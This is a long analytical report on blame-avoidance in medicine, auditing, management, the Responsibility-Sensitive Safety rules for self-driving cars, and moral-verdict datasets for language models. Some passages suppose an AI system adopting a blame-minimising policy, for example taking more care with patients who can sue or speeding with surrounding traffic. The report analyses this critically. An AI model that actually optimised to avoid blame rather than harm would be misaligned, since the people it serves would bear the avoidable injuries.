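If the estimates are right, the threat of a lawsuit leads doctors to spend money that does patients little good. That cost is real, but it is much milder than the harm in the invented examples and smaller than some people claim. Artinger and colleagues cite an estimate that defensive decisions account for 30% of US health spending, but a clinical review also called *Defensive Medicine* puts most estimates at less than 3%. The military results are much closer to the lower figure.

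The same review describes a study in which doctors whose hospital patients cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost $19,725. Higher spending seems to protect doctors from claims. The extra care may have prevented injuries, which in the model would lower the probability of harm, or it may only have made the doctors look careful when an injury occurred, which would lower the blame for it. The number of claims can't show which happened.

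*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more low-risk patients where malpractice claims were more common. But both rates fell between 2008 and 2017, so other changes over that decade may explain part of the association.

Fear of blame can also lead doctors to do less, as in childbirth. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found that immunity increased caesarean sections in the same military system, again with no measurable harm to patients. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* reports an increase of about 4%, in data on just over a million births. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about errors of commission may treat patients less. A doctor chooses to perform a caesarean, so a parent can easily trace an injury to it.

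Gruber also thinks that the fear of lawsuits may do some good here. Doctors in effect earn more for a caesarean than for an ordinary delivery, which gives them a reason to perform too many, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to perform fewer. A distorted incentive can therefore improve decisions if it offsets another. Relying on this in a machine would be risky, because a developer who later removed only one of the distortions would make the machine's choices worse.

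### Whether liability makes patients safer

Defenders of malpractice law say its main purpose is to make doctors more careful, and there is evidence that it does. Many US states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering, which makes injuring a patient less costly. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries and complications in hospitals became more common after states introduced caps. An earlier version, whose abstract Public Citizen reprints, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety generally fell. But deaths did not rise, according to a report on Black's research by Relias Media, a publisher for hospital staff.

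Most other studies have found no such benefit. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The review found no link between liability and avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Of the 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction, five found a significant association in at least some analyses.

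*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argues that the review's method may have hidden a real effect. The review combined studies of subtle legal changes with studies of claims and insurance premiums. Doctors often have an incomplete understanding of the law, and their views hardly vary with their actual legal risk. A small legal change that few doctors know about would not alter their behaviour, even if they respond to the threat of lawsuits in general. The same reasoning suggests that people's behaviour depends more on the blame they expect than on the blame they would actually receive.

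What doctors are liable for may also matter. Some states have changed the standard by which courts decide whether a doctor was negligent. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found that care may improve when that standard is raised. They found no decline in care when the standard was lowered or when damages were capped. The result on caps conflicts with Zabinski and Black's. The result on standards is more promising for anyone designing rules, because it suggests that telling doctors what they must do can improve care even if changing the size of the penalty does little.

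Evidence from outside medicine is less favourable to liability. Rubin and Shepherd studied accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles in US states from 1981 to 2000. They associate limits on liability in that period with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall, although they associate one type of reform with more deaths. Lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people bought more of them. If so, manufacturers' efforts to avoid blame by raising prices or withdrawing products led to deaths that nobody traced to them.

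Liability probably prevents some injuries, especially where doctors would otherwise be careless, and also leads to many tests of little value. The military study does not rule out the first effect, because the same hospitals also treated dependants who could sue, and their doctors may have kept careful habits with everyone. An AI system might not carry caution over in this way. If it could tell which patients were able to sue, a policy of minimising blame would lead it to take more care with them than with the rest.

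### Auditors who find nothing

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate. They are supposed to exercise professional scepticism, which means questioning the evidence and following up anything that doesn't fit. Usually there is an innocent explanation, and the extra work has taken hours and perhaps annoyed the client without uncovering a problem.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and colleagues asked supervisors to evaluate a staff auditor who had investigated an inconsistency. The auditor's conduct was the same in every version, but the result differed. Supervisors gave lower evaluations when the investigation found no misstatement (error or fraud in the accounts), even though the scepticism had been appropriate. Auditors who consulted their superiors during the investigation received better evaluations, but the gap remained. According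 to IFAC's *Research insights auditor professional skepticism part I*, it remained even when the evaluators had approved the investigation themselves. Staff auditors also expected their superiors to judge them by the result.

This is outcome bias, and it has a consequence for safety. In the model's terms, a supervisor always notices a budget overrun and knows who caused it, but a misstatement that an auditor doesn't look for may never come to light. An auditor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason not to look.

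Later experiments have reproduced the gap, but researchers disagree about what it means. In two experiments with practising auditors, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues separated the effects of acting sceptically, the result and the extra cost. Supervisors again rated auditors who found a misstatement higher than those who did not. But they seemed to be rewarding success, and did not penalise auditors who found nothing or went over budget.

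The difference matters a great deal to an auditor deciding whether to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one investigation in ten finds a misstatement and that supervisors rate success three points above failure. If success earns +2 and failure −1, investigating has an average value of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, so an auditor who does nothing and scores 0 does better. If success earns +3 and failure 0, the average is +0.3. An experiment that measures only the gap between success and failure cannot distinguish these cases, so Marshall and colleagues' results are a serious challenge to the claim that audit firms discourage scepticism.

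Rewarding auditors once for careful work that finds nothing can backfire. *Do rewards encourage professional skepticism*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, studied what auditors do after such a reward. According to an earlier version of the paper, 112 senior auditors imagined having just done some justified checks that found nothing. Half received a good evaluation for this and half a middling one. They then examined a client whose sales had grown although other figures, such as its number of customers, had fallen.

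The reward made auditors less sceptical about this client, apparently because they saw it as lucky and unlikely to be repeated. They recognised that the figures didn't fit, but did not become more willing to investigate as the warning signs grew more severe. They were also less willing to tell their manager about the most severe signs. However, auditors did become more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded justified scepticism, so people who expect blame evidently need more than one good experience before they stop protecting themselves.

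Supervisors face similar pressure from their own superiors. In a survey of 127 supervisors, those who expected their superiors to reward scepticism gave better evaluations to a subordinate whose checks had found nothing. An easier remedy may be to have supervisors consider the situation from the auditor's point of view. In an experiment reported in *A Matter of Perspective*, supervisors who did this first gave higher evaluations to auditors whose checks had found nothing.

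### Managers who choose the second-best option

Defensive decisions are also common where lawsuits are rare. Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if the decision-maker chose an option that protected them from negative consequences instead of the one that was best for the organisation. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component".

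The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. One manager was fairly confident that a senior colleague was harming the team, but kept him on to avoid a conflict. Some services then stalled for 16 months, and people began looking for other jobs. Another manager chose an internal applicant over a better-qualified outsider because of pressure from superiors.

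It is hard to tell how much of this was due to blame. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the managers' examples and pressure from superiors for 19%, but others concerned a lack of staff or motivation. A manager who kept a bad IT supplier because finding a new one was too much effort was not obviously avoiding blame. But managers may have been reluctant to admit to defensive decisions, and superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation on.

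Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to mistakes by looking for causes instead of culprits. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and both measures came from the same questionnaire, so managers who were unhappy at work might have answered both negatively. A later experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation, who made more defensive decisions when it seemed unsafe to admit mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. The paper estimates that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue, though it describes this as a first estimate.

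Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying. If the investment loses money, many others will have made the same mistake, whereas a manager who stayed out and missed a rise would have to explain why. A car that minimises blame might similarly speed when the traffic around it is speeding, if people rarely blame one car for driving like all the others.

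By their own account, most of these managers chose what they thought best in most of their important decisions. People usually care about their work and colleagues as well as their reputations. A machine whose only objective was to minimise blame would always choose the less blameworthy option, however small the difference in blame. The human evidence may therefore understate the problem for machines, depending on what training actually teaches them to pursue.

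### Accountability for the process and for the outcome

Having to answer to others can also improve people's decisions. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, which is having to answer for results, from process accountability, which is having to explain how a decision was reached. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on both and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or have no effect, depending on its form. It works best when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience that is well informed and cares about accuracy, and whose views they don't know.

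Each of these conditions makes it harder to prepare an excuse. People who know what their audience wants can simply say it. If they don't know, the best preparation is to consider the objections anyone might raise, which also tends to improve the decision. People who learn only after acting that they must explain themselves tend to look for justifications for what they did. Accountability for outcomes has a similar effect. Someone who will answer for a failing project has a reason to keep spending on it, because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake.

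Blame after a crash meets few of these conditions. The audience knows the outcome, often knows little about driving, and has opinions that a company can predict. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, shows the danger of a predictable audience. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

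Process accountability has weaknesses too. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review the experiments in its favour but also point to blind spots in them. In practice, a bad process can be easy to defend. The doctor who scans all 10,000 patients can document every decision, and a reviewer who asks only whether the doctor was thorough will approve, so the reviewer also has to ask about the two cancers.

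A car's policy needs the same scrutiny. Before any crash, a reviewer could ask the company to justify having its cars stay at the kerb in all 1,000 cases when this leads to five injuries instead of one. The company might argue that injuring a van driver is worse than letting a van injure a child. It would then have to persuade the reviewer that this difference justifies four more injuries, and the fact that staying at the kerb attracts fewer complaints wouldn't show that.

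## A driving rule built on fault: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the clearest case of fault written into a machine's rules. Three researchers at Mobileye, a developer of self-driving technology, published it in 2017. RSS checks each command that the driving software proposes and rules out any that could make the car the cause of a crash, but it does not choose the car's route or steer it. A car that obeys RSS has something like a blame-minimising policy, except that blame is determined by formulas rather than by the public.

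### Why Mobileye did not promise zero crashes

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car on a busy road with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. Since no way of driving can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, the researchers aimed instead for a car that never causes one and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

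They also considered judging an automated car by its driving record. They expected society to tolerate very few deaths caused by machines, so they wanted the car to be a thousand times safer than a human driver. By their figures, human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 mph. Testers would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car was a thousand times better, and start again whenever engineers changed its planning software. Luck could also mislead testers, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has about a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatal crash.

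A proof avoids this problem if its assumptions are true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove that a car follows people's understanding of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They also wanted the rules to allow normal driving, because a timid car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. These two aims conflict whenever extra caution would slow the car down.

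### From blame to proper response

The early version of the paper defines blame explicitly. Blame for a crash between two cars depends on what was happening at the "Blame Time", the earliest moment when one car was in the other's path and the gap between them was unsafe. If one car was already following the other, the rear car is to blame. If one had just cut in, both are to blame, unless one of them was near the centre of the lane and not moving sideways faster than the other. The main theorem is that a car obeying the rules "will never make accidents of its blame".

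The latest version, from October 2018, presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care. It renames "Blame Time" to "Danger Threshold time", although a few definitions still contain the old term. A car is now "responsible" for a crash if it failed to make the "proper response" to a dangerous situation. Amnon Shashua, who is also Mobileye's chief executive, had already described the rules more broadly in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), as a formal account of common-sense human judgment about driving.

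Some of this is only rewording, since the car at fault in both versions is the one that broke the rules. But a car can make a proper response before a crash, whereas blame comes afterwards. A car that follows too closely breaks the rules whether or not the car in front brakes. Under RSS, the Elm Street and Oak Street cars would therefore get the same verdict on their approach speed, whereas people who each hear about only one car often reach different verdicts. RSS also ignores who made the car and whether people like the company. On these points, it is a clear improvement on the blame judgments it is based on.

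### The safe following distance

The best-known part of RSS is a formula for how far a car should stay behind the one in front. It imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to react and, in the worst case, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less sharply than the front car. The gap has to be large enough for the rear car to stop in time:

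d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max,accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_max,accel)² ÷ (2 × a_min,brake) − v_f² ÷ (2 × a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The table defines the symbols and gives values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (67 mph) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
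| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a_max,accel | Most the rear car might accelerate while it reacts | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Least the rear car will brake once it has reacted | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | Most the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The rear car travels 31 metres in the second it takes to react, including 1 metre from acceleration. It is then moving at 32 m/s and needs 32² ÷ 8 = 128 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² ÷ 16 = 56.25 metres. The safe gap is 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

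At this speed, the common advice to stay two seconds behind leaves only 60 metres. But if the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the formula requires less than 39 metres. The choice of values therefore determines whether RSS is stricter or more lenient than the advice people learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave that choice to discussions with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The formula therefore does not determine whose norms a car should follow.

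Once the gap is too small, the rear car must make the proper response. It has one response time in which to react, and must then brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again. The front car must never brake harder than a_max,brake.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting. If one car gets too close behind another in the same lane, the rear car has to brake. The paper proves that if every road user responds properly, there will be no collisions.

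Other road users will not always respond properly, so RSS includes a further duty. In Mobileye's current wording, "If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must." The car may even break a traffic law to do so, for example by crossing a solid line. A rule designed only to keep the car from being at fault would not need this duty.

### Right of way and hidden pedestrians

Under RSS, right of way "is given, not taken". Suppose a car approaches a junction on a green light, but another car has run the red light and is stuck in the middle. If the first car has room to stop, it must, and it is responsible for the crash if it doesn't. A car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car is far enough away to stop, it must brake, but if it is too close to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her.

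Hidden pedestrians are harder to deal with, and the two versions of RSS differ in substance on them. In the early version, a car that hits a pedestrian is always to blame unless the car has stopped, the pedestrian runs into its side, or the pedestrian is running implausibly fast. The paper adds that the car has to be ready for a child hidden between parked cars. The Oak Street car hit a child who was running at an ordinary speed, so it would be to blame.

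The latest version lets a car make "reasonable assumptions" about what it can't see, including that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path. On that assumption, the Oak Street car is not responsible as long as it braked properly once the child appeared. It would be responsible under an earlier version of the company's rules, even though both versions are built on the same idea of fault.

The later verdict still depends on the maximum speed at which RSS requires a car to expect hidden road users to be moving. This limit can vary with the place. If the limit outside the school is 1 m/s and the child was running at 3 m/s, her speed was unreasonable and the car is not at fault. If the limit is 4 m/s, the car should have approached more slowly. Mobileye's website says automated cars need extra caution in places such as a crowded school drop-off zone, which suggests a high limit there.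 But whoever chooses the limit then determines who is at fault in a case like Oak Street.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain that traffic would never move if cars behaved as though every parked car hid a child about to run out, so some assumption is unavoidable. They suggest basing it on how likely a child is to be there. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and if a ball rolls into the road, the car should slow to a crawl. This proposal is sensible, but it makes the car's behavior depend on the probability of harm rather than on a judgment about whether a running child is behaving reasonably.

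RSS also allows for crashes that are nobody's fault. For example, a car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway when the front car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car that the follower cannot avoid. The follower was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping its own safe distance. The front car broke that rule but wasn't in the crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no one is clearly responsible. The follower could have prevented the crash by always leaving enough room to stop completely, which they estimate at about 45 metres for a car doing 30 m/s with good brakes. They reject this as impractical because motorway drivers often leave much less.

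### Shashua's challenge to critics

Some readers of the first version suspected that Mobileye wanted to protect manufacturers from lawsuits. Shashua replied in November 2017 that this was a misunderstanding, and that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". He also said that to find fault with RSS, critics would need to describe a crash where it assigns blame contrary to common sense. He had found none after reviewing 37 crash types that cover 99.4% of the roughly 6 million crashes in a US government study.

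*Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Mobileye's later analysis of those 37 types, contains something close to a counterexample. Suppose a car pulls out of a side street in front of a van that has the right of way. The van is far enough away to stop, but its driver is looking at a phone and hits the car. Under RSS, the van had to brake and the car could carry on, so only the van is responsible. Mobileye concedes that people would often give some of the blame to the car that violated the right of way.

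Mobileye replies that the disagreement is harmless because RSS never clears an automated car that people would blame. An automated car on the main road will brake for anyone who pulls out, so it will not behave like the van in this example. But an automated car could be the one pulling out, and RSS would then clear it even though, by Mobileye's own account, people often blame the car in that position.

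A bigger problem is that the test compares RSS with people's views of fault. The experiments on outcomes and hindsight found that those views can change with facts unrelated to how well anyone drove. Even if RSS matched common sense in every crash, a car that obeyed it could still hurt people whom a more cautious car would not have hurt. The motorway pile-up is one example, and Oak Street may be another.

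### Causing a small crash to avoid a big one

Shashua himself raises the hard case of a car that could escape a collision a human driver has caused by causing a second one that looks less serious. RSS forbids this, though it lets the car do almost anything else to escape. He argues that judging severity is subjective and that the car may not know everything that matters, such as whether there is a baby in the back seat of the car it would hit.

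This is a good reason for caution when the two crashes look similar, but a much weaker one when they don't. There might be a baby in either car, so this uncertainty is no general reason to prefer the crash the car is already heading for. RSS would forbid the Oak Street car from hitting an empty parked van even if that were the only way to miss the child, although according to the Path Model, people would largely excuse the damage. If they would, this is the kind of example Shashua asked for, a crash in which RSS conflicts with common sense.

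Other arguments for the ban are stronger than the one he gives. A car's sensors can be wrong, and a car that is allowed to hit things might cause a real crash to avoid one that was never going to happen. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing would also object to injuring a bystander to save the car's passengers. But neither argument requires a complete ban. Engineers could permit the second collision only when sensor confidence is very high and the car would damage only property.

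Shashua says society could relax the ban by adding "blame transitivity" to RSS. Whoever started the chain of events would then be responsible for every crash in it. If a van swerves into an automated car's lane and the car scrapes a third vehicle to avoid it, the van's driver would be responsible for the scrape.

Blame transitivity would let the car choose the smaller crash but give it no reason to. If the van's driver is responsible for whatever follows, the car is equally blameless whether it scrapes a fence or hits a cyclist. Engineers would still have to add an estimate of harm, which Shashua wanted to avoid. The idea also works badly on Oak Street, where the chain of events starts with a child running into the road.

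*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes the related criticism that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from the proper response and someone else benefits. One example is the car that could pull out from the kerb to shield a child from a van. Under RSS, the car is responsible for the van driver's injury if it pulls out too close to the van, because that is an unsafe move, but it has no responsibility for the child's injury if it stays put. In the earlier invented example, a fleet that followed this rule would let five children be seriously injured for each van driver it spared.

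### What the proof takes for granted

The mathematics of RSS has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following the lengthways rules do not collide. But the proof is about cars in a model, and a real car has to obtain the values that go into the formula.

Koopman and colleagues examined how hard that is. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed one of them, Weast, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulties. A car cannot detect how good another car's brakes are, and the other car's owner may have fitted better tyres. Its own braking ability may also be uncertain, because brakes can overheat or get wet in puddles. A car can also take longer to stop on hills and bends. The two cars may be on different surfaces, for example if the front car is on a cleared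 track and the rear car is on ice.

They calculated the safe distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of their results, with braking as a multiple of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Braking of the rear car | Braking of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
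| 0.1–0.3 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | Over 1 g | 727.2 m |

A car that always planned for the worst conditions would stay 727 metres behind the one in front, which would be unacceptable on a dry summer day. If it assumed good conditions instead, it could drive normally, but the safety proof would not cover icy roads. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own proven safe distance. The car would estimate which set it was in and switch between them. It could still pick the wrong set, and no proof can rule that out.

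Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula itself, which compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car in the example above brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car gains 3 metres on the front car while it reacts and another 4.5 before it has slowed to the same speed, so it would hit the front car unless it started at least 7.5 metres back. They supply a corrected formula for such cases.

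### IEEE 2846

RSS has influenced technical standards, though more as a list of assumptions than as a theory of fault. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry alliance has approved a standard based on RSS. The main international standard is IEEE 2846, which the engineers' professional body IEEE (2022) published in April 2022. Weast chaired the group for more than two years while it wrote the standard, and IEEE reported that Francesca Favaro of Waymo then took over as acting chair.

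IEEE 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a given situation, such as how hard the car in front might brake. A companion document helps developers work out suitable values for these assumptions. The standard is neutral between RSS and its rivals. IEEE states that it doesn't cover errors in what a car perceives and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

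The group has continued with little visible involvement from Mobileye. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment covering more situations and types of road user. The report listed eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

A shared list of assumptions is useful even to people who reject RSS. A regulator can use it to ask, before any crash, how fast a company expects a hidden child to run. If two companies give different answers, they can then argue about how fast children run instead of who was to blame.

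Researchers also use RSS to analyse simulated crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each crash with a reference driver's response in place of the tested car's. RSS is one of three reference drivers, but only as a secondary check. The main reference driver brakes by degrees instead of switching sharply between safe and unsafe, which the paper describes as closer to how people drive.

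### Counting claims and counting crashes

A company can measure safety as RSS does, by counting the harm its cars were at fault for, or it can count every crash they were in. Waymo's record allows a rough comparison of the two measures, but it doesn't test RSS itself, because Waymo has its own driving system.

Insurance claims are the closest thing to a record of fault, because people claim against a car's insurer when they think the car was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of Waymo's driving and, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human-driven vehicles.

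Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. The newest covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026. An earlier one covered 220 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports its figures for pedestrians and airbags.

| What is counted | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for bodily injury | 25 million | 92% |
| Claims for property damage | 25 million | 88% |
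| Crashes causing any injury | 270 million | 82% |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 270 million | 95% |
| Crashes injuring a pedestrian | 220 million | 93% |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 220 million | 82% |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes means Waymo's cars were in roughly 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,025. The Santa Monica crash should be among the 185, since the girl reported minor injuries. It would appear in a record of claims only if her family filed a claim.

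Injury claims fell by more than injury crashes did, possibly because Waymo's cars are better at not causing crashes than at avoiding crashes that others cause. But the gap may only reflect differences between the two studies, which cover different miles and periods and compare Waymo with different benchmarks.

Suppose the gap is real, and human drivers have 100 injury crashes and are at fault in 50. An automated fleet that cuts the crashes it causes by 92% would cause 4. If it has 18 crashes in all, an 82% reduction, other people caused the remaining 14. A company that looked only at fault would investigate only 4 of the 18 crashes, and it would not notice that its cars had avoided 36 of the 50 crashes that other people would have caused.

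Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars compensate for other drivers. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections. If other drivers cause a fair share of intersection crashes, for example by running red lights, a car could hardly achieve that reduction just by obeying the signals.

Counting every crash has drawbacks too. The count includes crashes that the automated car could not have prevented, such as when a van hits it from behind while it waits at a red light. The results also depend on where the cars drive, and Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Neither record would include the child hit by a van while an automated car waited at the kerb, because the automated car was not involved in that crash.

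The newest figures partly weaken Mobileye's objection to judging cars by their mileage. At 30 mph, 270 million miles takes 9 million hours. Human drivers would have about nine fatal crashes in that time, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate. That is enough driving to compare injuries with some confidence, but deaths only roughly. A fleet would need over a hundred times as many miles to show that it was a thousand times safer than people, so engineers will still need some way to check a software change before the fleet has driven enough miles to measure its effect.

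If the rules let cars assume that children hidden from view won't step into the road, hitting a child who does would not count as the car's fault. A company couldn't then tell from fault records whether slowing down outside schools prevents injuries, so it has to count those too.

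## What language models learn from blame verdicts and penalties

The engineers behind RSS wrote fault into formulas that anyone can inspect, but a language model can learn a standard of fault that nobody has written down. Developers can train it to imitate people's verdicts, or they can reward some of its answers and penalise others.

### From a forum post to a label

Much of the research on verdicts uses one Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?". People describe a conflict they took part in, and strangers reply with a comment and a short code for their verdict. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted about 1.26 million of these verdicts.

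In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) turned part of the forum into a data set for language models. It has 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. The table shows how the codes became labels and how often voters used each one in a set of 2,500 stories.

| Code | Meaning on the forum | Label: who is in the wrong | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
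| YTA | You're the asshole | The author | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| INFO | Not enough information | Unclear | 2.1% |

In one story, the author opened the door to a salesman, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it before the man could speak. A friend thought this was rude. All seven voters chose NTA, which under the forum's definitions means that the author is not to blame and the other party is (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026). The data set therefore records the salesman as the one in the wrong, and a model trained on that label would learn that salesmen are at fault for knocking. But the author had asked only about his own conduct, and some voters may have meant only that he had done nothing wrong.

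Half of the stories have eight verdicts or fewer, which makes the winning verdict unreliable. Suppose 60% of the forum's members would blame a story's author, and eight members picked at random vote. There is a 17% chance that most of the eight will clear the author and a 23% chance of a tie. Lourie and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew how the whole community would divide on every story would score only about 0.71 out of 1 at predicting the winning verdicts. People scored 0.49, and the best language models of the time scored about 0.30.

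For this reason, Lourie and colleagues also trained models to predict how the votes would divide, which is information a developer loses by keeping only the winning verdict. When an ordinary model gives a verdict a 50% chance, this can mean that the community is evenly split, or that it is unanimous but the model cannot predict which way. They changed the last step of the model's calculation so that its output could distinguish the two cases.

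### One side of the story

Forum voters know only what the poster tells them. Suppose the adult who let the girl out of the car on Oak Street asks the forum whether they were at fault. They will probably mention that the automated car came past at 20 mph, but may not mention that they stopped where an SUV hid her from the road. The car's maker would describe the incident differently. A model trained on such posts learns how strangers judge a one-sided account. This may help it predict how the public will react to the first news report of a crash, but not find out who was at fault.

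Most authors also write after something has gone wrong, so voters know the outcome. But some ask "Would I be the asshole?" about something they have not yet done, and Scruples marks these stories as hypothetical. Comparing the two kinds of story would be an unreliable test of how much outcomes affect the verdicts, because people who ask beforehand may be more careful than people who ask afterwards. A better test would ask new voters to judge stories about past events with the endings removed.

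The voters are also self-selected, and people who enjoy judging strangers presumably vote more than others. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* also found that voters blamed posters who described themselves as men more often than those who described themselves as women. This may be bias, or the men may have behaved worse in the conflicts they chose to post about.

Voters can also be influenced by earlier comments. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to make the votes more independent, but people can still read other replies before writing their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much other people's verdicts affect judgments. Their 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from the forum, then judged them again. Participants who learned nothing about other people's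 views changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of the second judgments. The figure was 15.9% among those who saw what share of forum members agreed and disagreed with them, although they saw no arguments. A thousand votes on a popular post may therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, the best-known attempt to teach a model morality from examples. It was trained on 1.7 million judgments. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It classified "killing a bear" and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong, but "killing a bear to save a child" as acceptable. On examples held back from training, Delphi gave the expected answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period.

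Delphi learned little from forum verdicts. Nearly nine in ten of its examples come from an earlier data set, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), which used the titles of about 30,000 forum posts but not the votes. Paid workers wrote rules of thumb about these and other situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Scruples supplied under 2% of the examples, all of them comparisons between pairs of actions.

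A rule about blenders concerns a kind of action rather than a particular outcome or culprit, so it is closer to a judgment of permissibility or wrongness than to blame. Delphi therefore avoids some of the problems of forum verdicts, but developers can learn little from it about the effects of training a model on blame.

Delphi judged "torturing a cat in secret" to be cruel, but found torturing a cat acceptable "if others don't see it". It also accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues report these answers as inconsistencies and suggest that adding a harmless-sounding phrase that usually accompanies good actions can flip a verdict. Delphi matched people's judgments very well on average but had not learned which facts could excuse an action.

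Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project. They point out that some of the verdicts are not moral ones, since drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise but not unethical. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a model of what people happen to believe, but a user who gets the answer "it's wrong" about a new case is being told how to act. If the user disagrees, nobody has to defend the answer. The workers who supplied the judgments could have given their reasons, but none of them holds the view that Delphi produces by combining those judgments.

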